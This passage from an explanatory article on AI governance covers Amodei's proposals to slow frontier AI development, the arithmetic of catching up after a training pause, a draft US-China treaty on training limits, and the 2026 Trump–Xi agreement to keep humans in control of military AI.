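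Amodei's answer is to slow China too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures might let the United States slow down without losing its lead. They could also convince the Chinese government that "pacing" is a way to hold China back, which is roughly what the government said in September.

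### Catching up after a pause

A pause can also lose much of its effect after it ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year, but companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold, the first run after the ban could use 7.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. The ban would delay new models while it lasted, but the frontier would then return to the path it was already on.

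If the ban also stopped work on algorithms, companies would end it with 2.5 times the computing power but no better methods. They would then need about six and a half months to make up for the missing threefold gain. Only a ban that also froze chips would cause a lasting delay of a full year. Chip purchases would probably fall somewhat anyway, since companies that can't train models have less use for new chips, but they could still use chips to sell access to their existing models.

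Rapid catch-up could be dangerous as well as disappointing. After a 7.5-fold jump, researchers would have a much more capable model without having studied the ones in between. Several small limits, each lifted when safety research reaches a milestone, would reduce this risk, which is one argument for Pachocki's proposal over a single long ban. Even a delay that developers later make up gives researchers time, and Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

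### Treaties and the Shenzhen meeting

A treaty that bound both China and the United States would directly address the objection about rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and monitors large collections of chips. Amodei wants a looser arrangement. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone.

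Trump and Xi began to cooperate on AI in the autumn. In September they agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they would keep competing. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he hadn't said whether the incident channel was working.

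The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The agreement covers military use of AI, so it does not stop developers in either country from training larger models.
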